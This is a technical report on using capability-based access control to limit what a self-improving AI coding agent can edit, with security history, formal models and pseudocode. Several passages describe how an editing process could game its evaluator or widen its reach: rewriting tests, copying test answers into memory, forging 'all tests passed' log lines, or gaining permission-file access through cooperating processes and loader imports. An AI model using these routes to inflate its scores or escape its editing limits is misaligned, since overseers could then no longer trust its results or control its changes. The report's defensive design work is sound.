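# Capability-based access control for limiting edits to an AI system, and what it cannot prevent

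## What can be edited in an AI system, and who may edit it

Capability-based access control is a computer security method for limiting what a program can do. To act on a file, a device or another program, a program must hold a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to that object with particular rights attached, such as the right to read or write. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), a survey of machines built on the idea, dates the first conceptual design to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT described a supervisor program for computers that run several programs at once.

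A recent use of capability-based access control is to limit how AI systems edit themselves. Some systems built on language models now rewrite their own instructions, tools and control code, and keep the versions that score better. The engineers who run such a system usually want it to change some parts and leave others alone. For example, they may want it to improve its search tool but not to rewrite a test so that every answer passes. One way to enforce this limit is to give the rewriting process capabilities only for the parts it may improve.

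AI researchers mostly use "capability" for what a model is able to do. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own programming work, requires an agent to improve its "problem-solving capability", meaning its skill. From here on, this report uses "ability" for a model's skill and "capability" only for a right that a program holds. A ten-line script may hold a capability to edit an agent's tests that the agent itself lacks, however great its ability. Unix programmers also use the word in "POSIX capabilities". *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that these are a fixed set of flags for broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the machine, so they are far too coarse to single out one file.

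### A coding agent in eight parts

The example throughout is a simple, imaginary coding agent. It consists of a language model inside a program that lets the model read a software project, run commands, change files and test the result. The agent has eight parts.

- Model weights: the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model responds.
- System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every task.
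- Memory: notes that the agent saves during one task and reads back in another.
- Tools: small programs that the model can call, such as a file editor or a search command.
- Improvement code: the program that studies past runs and writes changes to the agent.
- Evaluator: a set of test tasks, with the code and answers for scoring them.
- Permission file: the record of which process may do what to which part.
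- Logs: the record of what the agent did and how it scored.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides what can change in an agent into the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and the architecture that connects them. Engineers call everything around the model the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe it as the runtime software that turns a model's step-by-step predictions into sustained work. They also say that a harness open to editing must never control "its own permission boundaries, grading harness, or audit logs".

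The example follows that rule. Its system prompt, memory, tools and improvement code can be edited, while its evaluator, permission file, logs and weights are protected. Many self-improving systems also leave the weights frozen. Other divisions are possible. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe agents that may rewrite even the procedure that edits them, but also observe that every implemented system has some fixed boundary.

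Parts have no effect until a process, meaning a running program, uses them. The example has four processes. The proposer runs the improvement code. The runner runs the agent on tasks. The evaluator process runs the evaluator and produces a score. The host starts the other three, makes copies, installs the edits that succeed and enforces the permission file. The agent is editing itself, because the proposer and the runner call the same model.

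### One round of self-improvement

At the start of a round, the runner works through a batch of tasks and adds a line to the logs for each action. The proposer then reads the logs. If it finds, for example, that the agent keeps losing its place because the search tool returns thousands of lines at a time, it writes a new version of the tool that returns only the fifty best matches.

The host copies the four editable parts, and the proposer writes that new version into the copy, leaving the working agent unchanged. The evaluator process then supplies its test tasks without the answers, and the runner tries the copy on them. The evaluator process reads the results from the logs and adds a score. If the copy beats the current agent, the host installs it and the next round builds on it. Otherwise the host deletes the copy.

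Zhou and colleagues write the same loop as a few equations, here slightly simplified. Aₜ is the agent at round t, made up of its assets (such as memory and tools), its architecture and its weights:

- Run: (z, τ, f) = Execute(Aₜ, q, E)
- Propose: A′ = U(Aₜ, τ, f)
- Decide: Aₜ₊₁ = A′ if the candidate is accepted, and Aₜ otherwise

Here q is a task and E is the environment in which the agent A attempts it. The run yields software z, a record τ of what the agent did and saw, and feedback f such as test results. The update mechanism U turns the record and the feedback into a candidate agent A′. When the agent repairs a bug in a customer's project, it changes z but not A. Self-improvement means a change to A that later tasks will use.

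A does not include the acceptance test, the permission file or the logs, so in the formal model U cannot edit them. On a real computer, however, they are files, quite possibly on the same disk as the tools, and U is a program with whatever file access it was given at the start. Something therefore has to enforce the limits that the equations assume. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic picture of this enforcement, in which each object that needs protection has a wall around it, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. For a self-improving agent, the guard is the mechanism that allows or refuses each attempted edit.

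### The access matrix

A guard needs a record of who may do what, and the standard form is the access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes it as a table with a row for each domain (a context in which a program runs, here a process), a column for each object (here a part of the AI system), and the allowed kinds of access in the cells. With four processes and eight parts, the table has 32 cells.

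| | Model weights | System prompt | Memory | Tools | Improvement code | Evaluator | Permission file | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | run | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write, run | none | none | read |
| Runner | run | read | read, write | run | none | none | none | append |
| Evaluator process | none | none | none | none | none | read, run | none | read, append |
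| Host | all | all | all | all | all | all | all | all |

To "run" the weights means to send the model text and get its answer, without seeing or changing the numbers. To "append" means to add lines at the end of the logs without changing earlier ones. The proposer's write access applies to the copy.

Eleven of these cells grant nothing. In a real system with many thousands of files, nearly all of them would be empty, so storing the whole table is wasteful. Lampson describes two ways to divide it. An access-control list stores one column, kept with the object, and names everyone who may use that object. The list for the logs would be "proposer: read; runner: append; evaluator process: read, append; host: all". Capabilities store a row, so each process holds its own list of references with the rights attached. The runner would hold six rights across five references, to the weights, prompt,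 memory, tools and logs, and would have no reference to the other three parts.

Access-control lists and capabilities record the same cells of the matrix but have different rules for how those cells may change. Miller and colleagues argue that the matrix is only a snapshot, and that an account of a security mechanism is incomplete without these rules. They therefore call it a myth that the two schemes are equivalent, as many textbooks and security researchers have treated them. The schemes also differ in how a program asks for something. Under access-control lists, a program gives a file's name, which anyone may know, and the system separately checks whether the program may have the file. A capability is a reference that both identifies the file and grants the right to use it.

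An access-control list has to name its users, and these lists are hard to keep up to date when processes start and stop every minute. In practice, the lists therefore name user accounts. If a developer starts all four processes in the example from one account, the guard treats them as a single user, and the four rows of the matrix become one row with "all" in every column.

### Ambient authority, the usual default

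Ambient authority is the rights a program has because of who runs it, not because someone granted them for the task. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that a program exercises but does not select. In their example, a program asks Unix to open a file by giving the file's name, without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account running the program. So if the proposer can save a new search tool by naming its path, it can overwrite the evaluator by making the same call with the evaluator's path.

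*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy one file into another, "cp foo.txt bar.txt" and "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt". The first passes two file names to "cp", which must open the files itself and so needs the right to open any file the user might name. In the second, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to "cat" already open. On an ordinary Unix machine, "cat" still runs with all the user's rights, but it needs access only to those two files.

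Coding agents mostly follow the pattern of "cp". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes (enclosures that restrict a program's access to the rest of the machine) limit the authority of the agent as a whole, but they don't separate one part of the agent from another, which is the separation that matters for self-editing. Li and colleagues attribute the default to agent builders treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system treats a running program as possibly hostile. Convenience presumably also plays a part, since inherited rights take no work to set up.

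Under the opposing principle, least authority, a program should hold only the rights its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "least privilege" and argued for it partly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from abuse. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with a game of Solitaire, which needs a window to draw in, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, yet on common operating systems can read all the player's email. The matrix above only partly achieves least authority. In the round described earlier, the proposer needed to write to one search tool, but its row lets it rewrite all the tools, the prompt, the memory and its own program.

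### What the guard protects, and what it depends on

Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into unauthorized changes to information (failures of integrity), unauthorized reading of it (failures of confidentiality), and denial of its use to people entitled to it. Limiting edits mainly protects integrity, which an intruder can damage without reading the file. But the evaluator also needs confidentiality, because a proposer that could read the test answers could write them into the agent's memory and raise the score without changing the evaluator. The matrix therefore gives the proposer no right even to read the evaluator.

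No guard protects everything, since the guard itself has to run on something. The trusted base is whatever must behave correctly for the guard to hold. NIST's glossary defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The entry for the same term from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, adds that enforcement also depends on the correct input of the policy's settings, so it depends on people too. In the example, the base includes the processor, the operating system, the host and whoever fills in the permission file. "Trusted" means only that the guard depends on these parts, so a bug in the host may make the matrix worthless.

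Which components belong to the trusted base depends on the guarantee. The evaluator process has no right to write to the evaluator, so the guarantee that the evaluator stays unaltered does not depend on that process behaving correctly, but the guarantee that the scores are genuine does. The model and the proposer must be outside the base for both guarantees, because the proposer can rewrite the improvement code, which is its own program. Even if an engineer has read that program carefully, a different version may be running next week.

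### Direct and indirect reach

The proposer's row shows that it can write to four parts and not to the other four. This covers only its permissions, which in Miller and Shapiro's terms are what a program may do directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs, and can be much larger than its permissions.

For example, the proposer may only read the logs, but it can write to them indirectly. It may write tools, which the runner runs, and the runner may append to the logs. A tool written by the proposer can therefore add the line "all tests passed" without any process exceeding its permissions. If the evaluator process relies on the logs, the false line raises the score. The problem is worse if the evaluator process tests the agent's software by running it inside its own process, as a simple test script might, because code that the agent wrote then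 runs with the right to read the answers.

The proposer might also get around its limits by changing the permission file. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. The proposer seems unable to change its own permissions, since only the host can write to the permission file. But this protection holds only if the host never runs a script from the edited copy with the host's own rights, for instance to install a new tool, because such a script could change the file.

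To evaluate any guard, we ask which parts the editing process can change, directly or through other processes, whatever it tries. The answer depends on the rights in the matrix, the rules by which those rights can change, and the behavior of the trusted base. Because the process might try anything, we can't rely on what the proposer has done so far or what its instructions tell it to do. This makes the requirement what Saltzer and Schroeder call a negative one, met only if every route to a protected part is closed, including routes that nobody has thought of.

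## How an object capability gives or withholds the right to edit

With access-control lists, the host in the example checks every attempted edit against the permission file. With capabilities, the host reads the permission file when it starts the proposer and gives the proposer references to the parts it may change. The proposer can then edit any part for which it holds a reference that allows editing, and has no way to attempt an edit to any other part.

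*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; journal version 1966) describes how capabilities could work on a computer that many people share. A supervisor program keeps a list of capabilities, called a C-list, for each running computation. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, for instance by asking to write to item 3. The number refers only to that program's own list, which only the supervisor can change, so a program can't forge a capability by guessing numbers. Programs can pass capabilities on, however. Levy's chapter on *Early Capability Architectures* describes a "grant" operation, which copies a capability into a subordinate computation's list with whatever rights the superior specifies, and an "ungrant" operation, which deletes it.

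Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes the general form of this design, the object-capability model. An object in the model may be a whole process, a file or a three-line function. It can affect another object only by sending a message, such as "read" or "write this text", along a reference that it holds. Plain data, such as a number or a piece of text, needs no such reference, because any program that can work it out can have it. The proposer may well have the name of the evaluator's folder, "/agent/evaluator", but it cannot use that name to read or edit the evaluator without a reference.

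### Four ways to get a reference

Miller lists every way in which one object can come to hold a reference to another.

- Initial conditions: the object already held the reference when the system started.
- Creation: an object that creates another gets the only reference to it. If the proposer creates a new tool, no other process can use the tool until the proposer shares it.
- Endowment: a creator can build references that it already holds into the new object. The host does this when it starts the proposer.
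- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The host could introduce the proposer to the logs in this way, because it holds references to both.

The recipient of an introduction also learns what the reference is for. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, a blog post that applies object capabilities to AI, compares an introduction to handing a courier one parcel instead of the key to the house.

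Miller sums up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a developer wants to know whether the proposer can ever get a reference to the evaluator. The proposer didn't create the evaluator, which existed first, and the proposer held no references before the host started it. The reference would have to come, directly or through other processes, from the host or the evaluator process, the only two that hold it. The developer therefore has to read only those two programs, not the improvement code, which the proposer keeps rewriting.

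This reasoning fails if the proposer can get a reference to the evaluator by any fifth route. C++ lets a program turn a number into a pointer, so a proposer written in it could try one memory address after another until it found the evaluator. Ordinary Java has variables that any code in the same program can read and change. If the evaluator's code left a reference in one, the proposer's code could take it without an introduction. A proposer that could look inside the host's private state could take the reference from there. Miller excludes all of these from the model, and notes that the security of an object-capability program depends on what the underlying system makes impossible as well as what it makes possible.

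A self-editing agent loads new code in every round, so the most likely fifth route is probably the loader, the component that turns program text into a running object. Miller requires the loader to give the new object only the references that its caller lists. But many loaders also accept what he calls magic names, which are words in the code that the loader connects to a source of authority the caller never listed. A line that imports the file library in an ordinary scripting language works this way. A new search tool containing that line can open any file that the user's account can open, no matter which references the host withheld.

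### Starting the proposer

Given a loader without magic names, the host can put the proposer's row of the matrix into effect by choosing which references to build in:

```
to startProposer(agent, weights, logs):
    draft = copyEditableParts(agent)
    proposer = load(agent.improvementCode, {
        prompt: draft.prompt,
        memory: draft.memory,
        tools:  draft.tools,
        code:   draft.improvementCode,
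        scores: readOnly(logs),
        model:  askOnly(weights)
    })
    proposer.run()

to readOnly(file):
    return object with
        read(): return a copy of the text in file
```

The improvement code receives six names. The first four refer to the copies that it may edit. The name "scores" refers to a small object that reads the scores from the logs, and "model" refers to one that sends text to the model and returns the answer. The proposer has no direct reference to the logs or the weights, and no direct or indirect reference to the evaluator or the permission file. The code contains no explicit prohibitions, but if the improvement code uses the name "evaluator", that name refers to nothing. The function that starts the proposer doesn't receive the evaluator or the permission file either, so a mistake in that function can't pass them on.

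If "read" returned the live list of log entries instead of a copy, the proposer could change the scores through an object named "readOnly". Cosmos' *Object-Capability Model*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building blockchain applications from possibly malicious modules, warns that a function that receives a pointer to a value can also modify that value.

### Restricted views and revocable forwarders

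The "readOnly" object is an example of attenuation, which means passing on a weaker version of a right. The same technique can narrow the proposer's other rights. If the task is to repair the search tool, the host can pass a reference to that tool instead of one to the whole folder. It could also pass a view of the system prompt that allows adding sentences but not deleting them, or a view of the tool that rejects programs of more than 200 lines. An access-control list normally offers a fixed set of rights, such as read and write, whereas a view can apply any rule a programmer can write.

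Each view adds code to the trusted base, but Miller points out that a faulty view can do only limited damage because its authority is limited. A bug in "readOnly" might allow edits to the logs, but it can't allow edits to the evaluator, because "readOnly" has no reference to it.

The host also needs to take rights back. If the proposer could still write to the draft during testing, it could submit one search tool for scoring and swap in another before installation. A plain reference never expires, so the host has to prepare for this before handing it over. Miller describes a solution that Redell published in 1974, which puts a forwarding object between the holder and the target:

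```
to makeRevocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = object with
        any message m: if enabled, return target.m; else fail
    switch = object with
        off(): enabled = false
    return forwarder, switch
```

The host gives the proposer the forwarder and keeps the switch. While the switch is on, the forwarder behaves just like the target. When scoring begins, the host turns the switch off, and the forwarder stops working for the proposer and for any tool or process the proposer passed it to, even if the host has no record of who they are.

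### Membranes and sealed boxes

A forwarder can't fully revoke access if its target returns direct references to other objects. Suppose the host gives the proposer a forwarder to the tools folder. The proposer sends the message "open search", and the folder returns a direct reference to the search tool's file. That reference bypasses the forwarder, so it still works after the host turns the forwarder off.

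A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every reference that passes through it. All of its wrappers share one switch:

```
to wrap(x):
    if x is plain data: return x
    return object with
        any message m(args):
            if not enabled: fail
            return wrap(x.m(wrap each of args))
```

When the proposer opens the search tool through a membrane, it gets a wrapped reference to the file, so the host's switch cuts off its access to the folder and the file together. The membrane must also wrap any object the proposer sends to the folder. For example, the proposer might send an object that receives a message whenever a tool changes. If that object were not wrapped, the folder could send it a direct reference to a file.

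Plain data passes through unchanged, because revocation can't undo what has been read. If the proposer can read the test answers for even a second, it can copy them into the agent's memory. Revoking access afterwards can protect the evaluator's integrity from then on, but it can't make the answers secret again.

Sometimes a process must carry an object without being able to use it. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, described ways for one part of a program to protect itself against faults in another, including the seal, which works like a locked box. According to a later summary, *Protection in programming languages* (2016), a program can safely pass a sealed object to others because nobody can inspect the contents without the key that unseals it. In the example, one program might choose the test tasks and another do the scoring, with the runner carrying each task from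 the first to the second. The answer can be sent with the task in a sealed box that only the scoring program can open. The runner can't read or alter the answer, but it could swap the boxes of two tasks, so each box should also contain the question.

A related device, the trademark, proves where an object came from. Miller and Shapiro describe it as a pair of objects, a stamp that marks things and a guard that admits only marked things. If the evaluator process holds the only stamp for scores and the host accepts only stamped scores, the host will reject any score a tool makes itself. But a stamped score can still be wrong, for example if the evaluator process relied on a false line in the logs.

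### The confused deputy

Views and forwarders restrict the editing process itself, but that process may still be able to trick a program with more rights into acting for it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a license to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One day a user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system allowed the request because of the compiler's license, and the compiler overwrote the billing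 records with debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's for each request. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

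"The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler that had authority from two sources but could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to its statistics file, STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a reference to the billing file, BILL, could not pass one to the compiler. Each reference both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so the choice of file and the permission can't come from different people.

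The host in the example could make the compiler's mistake. Suppose it saves a test report wherever the proposer asks, and the proposer gives the path of the evaluator's answer file. The host has permission to write there, so it overwrites the answers. If the host accepts only a reference, the proposer can direct the report to the draft memory but not to the evaluator. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that programmers can make the same repair on ordinary Unix by having a launcher pass the compiler an open file, as the shell does for "cat". *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post on Semgrep's company blog, predicts that networks of AI agents will create many more confusable deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

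### Mistakes that a deputy can still make

A program that uses capabilities can still be a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues note that a deputy must remember the purpose of each right it holds. If it tries all its capabilities until one works, it can again use its own right for someone else's purpose.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), prove a more general limit. They call a program free of such attacks if, for each protected location r and each program c that the attacker might run, at least one of two conditions holds. Writing H(c, r) for the final contents of r after the attacker runs c, these are:

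- No control: H(c, r) = H(c′, r) for every other program c′ that the attacker might run.
- No need for a deputy: the attacker, using only its own rights, could have put the value H(c, r) into r.

Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, as at Tymshare, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can change to one the attacker can't. In another, the program writes either 41 or 42, depending on a setting the attacker controls.

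The host would have this flaw if it copied a list of "tools that need network access" from the draft into the permission file. The proposer could then determine the file's contents without ever referring to the file. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all such attacks if privileged code never holds a reference to a location that the attacker wants to change, but they concede that this restriction would make the language useless for almost any practical purpose.

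Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and stops the program from writing low-trust values to protected places. To catch the 41-or-42 case, the system must also track which branch the program took and why, which makes the program slower. Self-improvement is harder to handle because the score is supposed to depend on the proposer's edit, much as a compiler's bill may properly depend on the length of the user's program. The definition allows for this by letting programmers exempt, or "endorse", chosen pieces of code. The evaluator process would need such an exemption, so the proof would not cover whether its scores can be manipulated.

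### Permission and authority

In these attacks, the proposer's permissions stay the same while its authority, meaning everything it can bring about, grows. Its authority depends on how other programs respond to it. A proposer whose only permission is to send requests to the host would have complete authority if the host carried out every request. Miller and Shapiro remark that it's unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege was meant to minimize permissions or authority, and that the difference is enormous.

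The same distinction affects how a developer should check a system that uses views. The proposer can read the logs through "scores", but a list of permissions alone would suggest that it has no access to them. A diagram of who holds references to whom can instead overstate the proposer's access. Because the proposer can send messages to "scores", which holds a full reference to the logs, the diagram leaves open the possibility that the proposer might be able to write to them. Only the code of "readOnly" rules this out.

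Miller and Shapiro recommend using both kinds of reasoning. For programs that might be hostile, the developer should look only at the references each program holds and assume it does anything they allow. For a few small objects, such as a view or a forwarder, the developer can read the code and rely on what it does. In the example, the proposer and every tool it writes should be treated as programs that might be hostile.

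An audit based on permissions can give wrong results even when everyone behaves well. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro object that the list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder. Such a list would show less as programmers restrict access more carefully.

### Are capabilities and access-control lists equivalent?

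Miller and colleagues' case against equivalence, beyond the point that an access matrix leaves out the rules for changing it, rests on seven properties that they use to compare security models. Two of the models go by the name "capability" but behave differently. In one, capabilities are like door keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. In the other, they are object references of the kind described above. Five of the properties bear most directly on editing:

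| Property | Access-control lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object always conveys the right to use it | no | no | yes |
| A running program can create new holders of rights | not in practice | yes | yes |
| A program must select the right that it uses | no | yes | yes |
| Objects that others have rights to can hold rights themselves | unspecified | no | yes |
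| Passing on a right requires access to the recipient | unspecified | no | yes |

The last row also underlies their answer to the charge that capability systems can't keep rights from leaking.

The table compares the purest capability systems with access-control lists as people usually build them. Miller and colleagues call only the first property impossible for access-control lists. They acknowledge that Lampson's original proposal let each process hold rights separately, and a system built that way would keep the example's four rows separate. Part of their case is therefore about common practice, not what lists could do in principle.

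Rajani and colleagues compared capabilities and access control formally by giving one small programming language a set of rules for each. Every program that runs under their capability rules also runs under their access-control rules, but not the reverse. For example, the access-control rules let a program store a reference to a location it has no right to change, as long as it doesn't try to write there. The capability rules stop it from obtaining the reference at all. These capability rules are stricter than those of most real systems because they check every value against a written policy, which takes a lot of computation. Both sets of rules prevent a program from writing directly where the policy forbids it. A correct access-control list with one entry per process therefore protects the evaluator from a direct attempt to overwrite it as well as a capability does. The two differ when programs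 act for one another or pass rights on.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

Miller and colleagues argue that access through an object reference can be revoked, because a forwarder can stand between the holder and the target. They were replying to Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that with capabilities "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues accept that claim for keys, since nothing can stand between a key and its lock. They also grant that the forwarder doesn't remove any capability. After the host turns off the switch, the proposer still holds its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder is useless.

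On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but said that it "cheats a bit" by adding an extension to the model to answer complaints about what capabilities can't do. Bill Frantz, who had helped with the paper, conceded only that it has "an overtone of annoyance" at the persistence of the myths. Leichter's objection seems historically weak on revocation, since Redell described the forwarder in 1974 and it needs only ordinary objects and messages.

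The objection has more force in practice. The host must decide to use a forwarder before it hands over the reference, and if it passes a direct reference by mistake, it has no forwarder to switch off. With an access-control list, an administrator can delete an entry at any time without having planned for it, and can see on one list who has direct access. A self-improving agent can avoid much of this problem by starting a new proposer in each round and ending the old one, since a process's references disappear with it. But any reference the old proposer passed to a longer-lived process would survive, so the host still needs a forwarder or a membrane wherever that could happen.

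## Calculating and proving how far an editing process can reach

The proposer in the example starts with write access to four of the eight parts. That number can grow, because processes can pass rights to one another. The proposer's reach is the set of parts it could write to after some sequence of steps that the rules allow. A developer can work out this set by hand for a system this small.

### Reach in the eight-part example

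The access matrix can be drawn as a graph in which each process and each part is a point, and each right is an arrow from a process to a part. A line joins any two processes that share a channel able to carry capabilities. A shared text file does not count, because it can carry the evaluator's name but not a capability for it.

The host has to stay out of the graph. It holds every right and could hand over any of them, so including it would make the reach eight in every design. The developer has to check the host's code separately. For the other three processes, the calculation is short:

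```
to reach(start):
    group = {start}
    repeat until group stops growing:
        for each line between x and y:
            if x or y is in group, add both
    return every part that some member of group may write
```

In the original matrix, no line joins the proposer to the runner or the evaluator process, so the group contains only the proposer. Its reach is four.

Suppose a developer gives the runner a capability to write to the permission file so that tools can request network access. The developer also opens a channel through which the runner can send broken tools back to the proposer as objects. Either change might pass a review by itself. Together they put the runner in the proposer's group and let the runner send the proposer its capability for the permission file, so the reach is now five.

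The fifth part, the permission file, lets the proposer gain access to the other three, because the host hands out references according to that file. If the proposer adds lines giving itself write access to the weights, the evaluator and the logs, a correctly working host will give it access to all eight parts in the next round.

The runner's capability would be dangerous even without the new channel. The runner runs tools that the proposer wrote, and if those tools can use all the runner's references, one of them can edit the permission file directly. A careful developer therefore also draws a line from each process to whoever writes its code. In the original matrix this extra line leaves the reach at four, since the only part the runner can write to is the memory. (It can also append to the logs, which the count leaves out.)

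The calculation assumes that every process in the group will cooperate, so the proposer may not actually get access to every part inside the reach. As Miller and Shapiro put it, a bound of this kind can give a reliable "no" or "maybe".

### Rules for which no algorithm can do the calculation

The example's only rule for changing rights is that a process may pass on what it holds along a channel. Operating systems have many more rules. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether one algorithm could do the calculation for any set of rules.

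Their model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and if so, carries out a series of basic operations. It can enter a right into a cell or delete one, and it can create or destroy a subject (such as a process) or an object (such as a file). The example's rule looks like this:

```
command passOn(giver, receiver, part)
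    if channel in (giver, receiver) and
       write in (giver, part)
    then enter write into (receiver, part)
```

A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. Since any useful system lets people share things, leaks are often harmless, and Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting trustworthy subjects from the matrix before testing it, which is the reason for leaving out the host.

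"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along an endless tape and rewrites one symbol at a time. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A further right marks the machine's position and current state.

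Each instruction of the machine then becomes a command that checks the rights at one position and changes them. When the machine moves onto fresh tape, the command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. The same construction also gives one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can tell which starting matrices are safe.

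Harrison and colleagues found two restrictions that make safety decidable, but neither helps much with a self-editing agent. One is to let each command perform only a single operation. However, creating a new tool and giving its creator the right to edit it takes two operations. (They also placed the problem for one-operation systems in NP, a class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected a mistake in that proof.)

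The other restriction is to forbid creation. Only finitely many matrices are then possible, so an algorithm could in principle try them all. But the example's 32 cells, with four kinds of right (read, write, run and append), already allow 2¹²⁸ matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that the general problem without creation is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

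A rule like "passOn" is much easier to analyze because it only adds rights. Applying it never rules out a later step, so a program can apply it wherever possible until nothing changes. This takes at most 128 additions in those 32 cells. The commands in the Turing machine proof delete some rights as they add others, so their order matters.

Under some rules, it is possible to calculate how far rights will spread, though people often take the 1976 result to mean that it never is. According to a footnote by Miller and Shapiro, the result shows only that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which the question is undecidable. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever users control access to their own objects. For the well-known Graham-Denning scheme, which is of this kind, they give an algorithm whose running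 time grows with the cube of the input size.

### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the 1976 result, to study the same question for one set of four rules. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the model as a graph whose arrows represent rights. Two rights are special, t for "take" and g for "grant".

- Take: if x has t over y, and y has a right r over z, then x can acquire r over z.
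- Grant: if x has g over y, and x has a right r over z, then x can give y the right r over z.
- Create: x can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its own rights.

Suppose first that every point is active, like a process. Then p can acquire the right r over q under a simple condition:

can-share(r, p, q) ⟺ some point s has r over q, and a path of t and g arrows joins p to s

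The arrows on the path may point either way, which is surprising at first. If the proposer has only g over the runner, it can give rights to the runner but seemingly can't receive any. Snyder shows how to get around this, here with the example's names:

1. The proposer creates an empty folder, over which it holds t and g.
2. The proposer grants the runner g over the folder.
3. The runner grants the folder its right to write to the permission file.
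4. The proposer takes that right from the folder.

A one-way channel for capabilities therefore gives no protection if both ends cooperate, and the reach calculation was right to ignore direction.

Files and other passive points complicate the condition because they can't apply rules themselves. Snyder divides the graph into "islands", groups of active points joined by t or g arrows, and "bridges", certain patterns of arrows that let rights cross passive points from one island to another. In both versions of the model, an algorithm can test the condition in time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows.

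The algorithm works even though processes can create any number of new points. A new point is at first connected only to its creator, and the take and grant rules connect only points that a path already joins. Creating points can therefore lengthen the paths within a connected region of the graph, but it can't link two separate regions. In the Turing machine proof, by contrast, new subjects serve as additional memory for an unlimited computation.

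Can-share assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also defines theft, in which p acquires a right although nobody who held it at the start grants it away. Theft requires that p can get t over one of those holders. In the folder example, nobody has t over the runner, so the proposer can't steal the right and needs the runner to carry out step 3. Snyder calls the smallest number of active points that must take part the "conspiracy", which here is two. Needing two is less reassuring here than in many systems, because the proposer writes the tools that the runner runs and may be able to make the runner take part.

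The difference between the two models matters to a designer when someone wants to add a rule. Suppose a new rule tells the host to give a tool network access after ten passed tests and remove its access to memory at the same time. That rule tests conditions, adds one right and deletes another, so the take-grant theorem no longer covers the system. The designer can drop the rule, or calculate as if every tool already had network access and never lost any rights. That calculation overestimates how far the editing process can reach, but anything it rules out is still out of reach in the real system.

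### seL4's integrity theorem

A calculation about rights is useful only if the computer enforces the rules it is based on. The system with the best-proven enforcement is seL4, an operating system kernel (the program that controls the hardware for all other programs). It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). Programs on seL4 can use memory, processor time and message channels only through capabilities.

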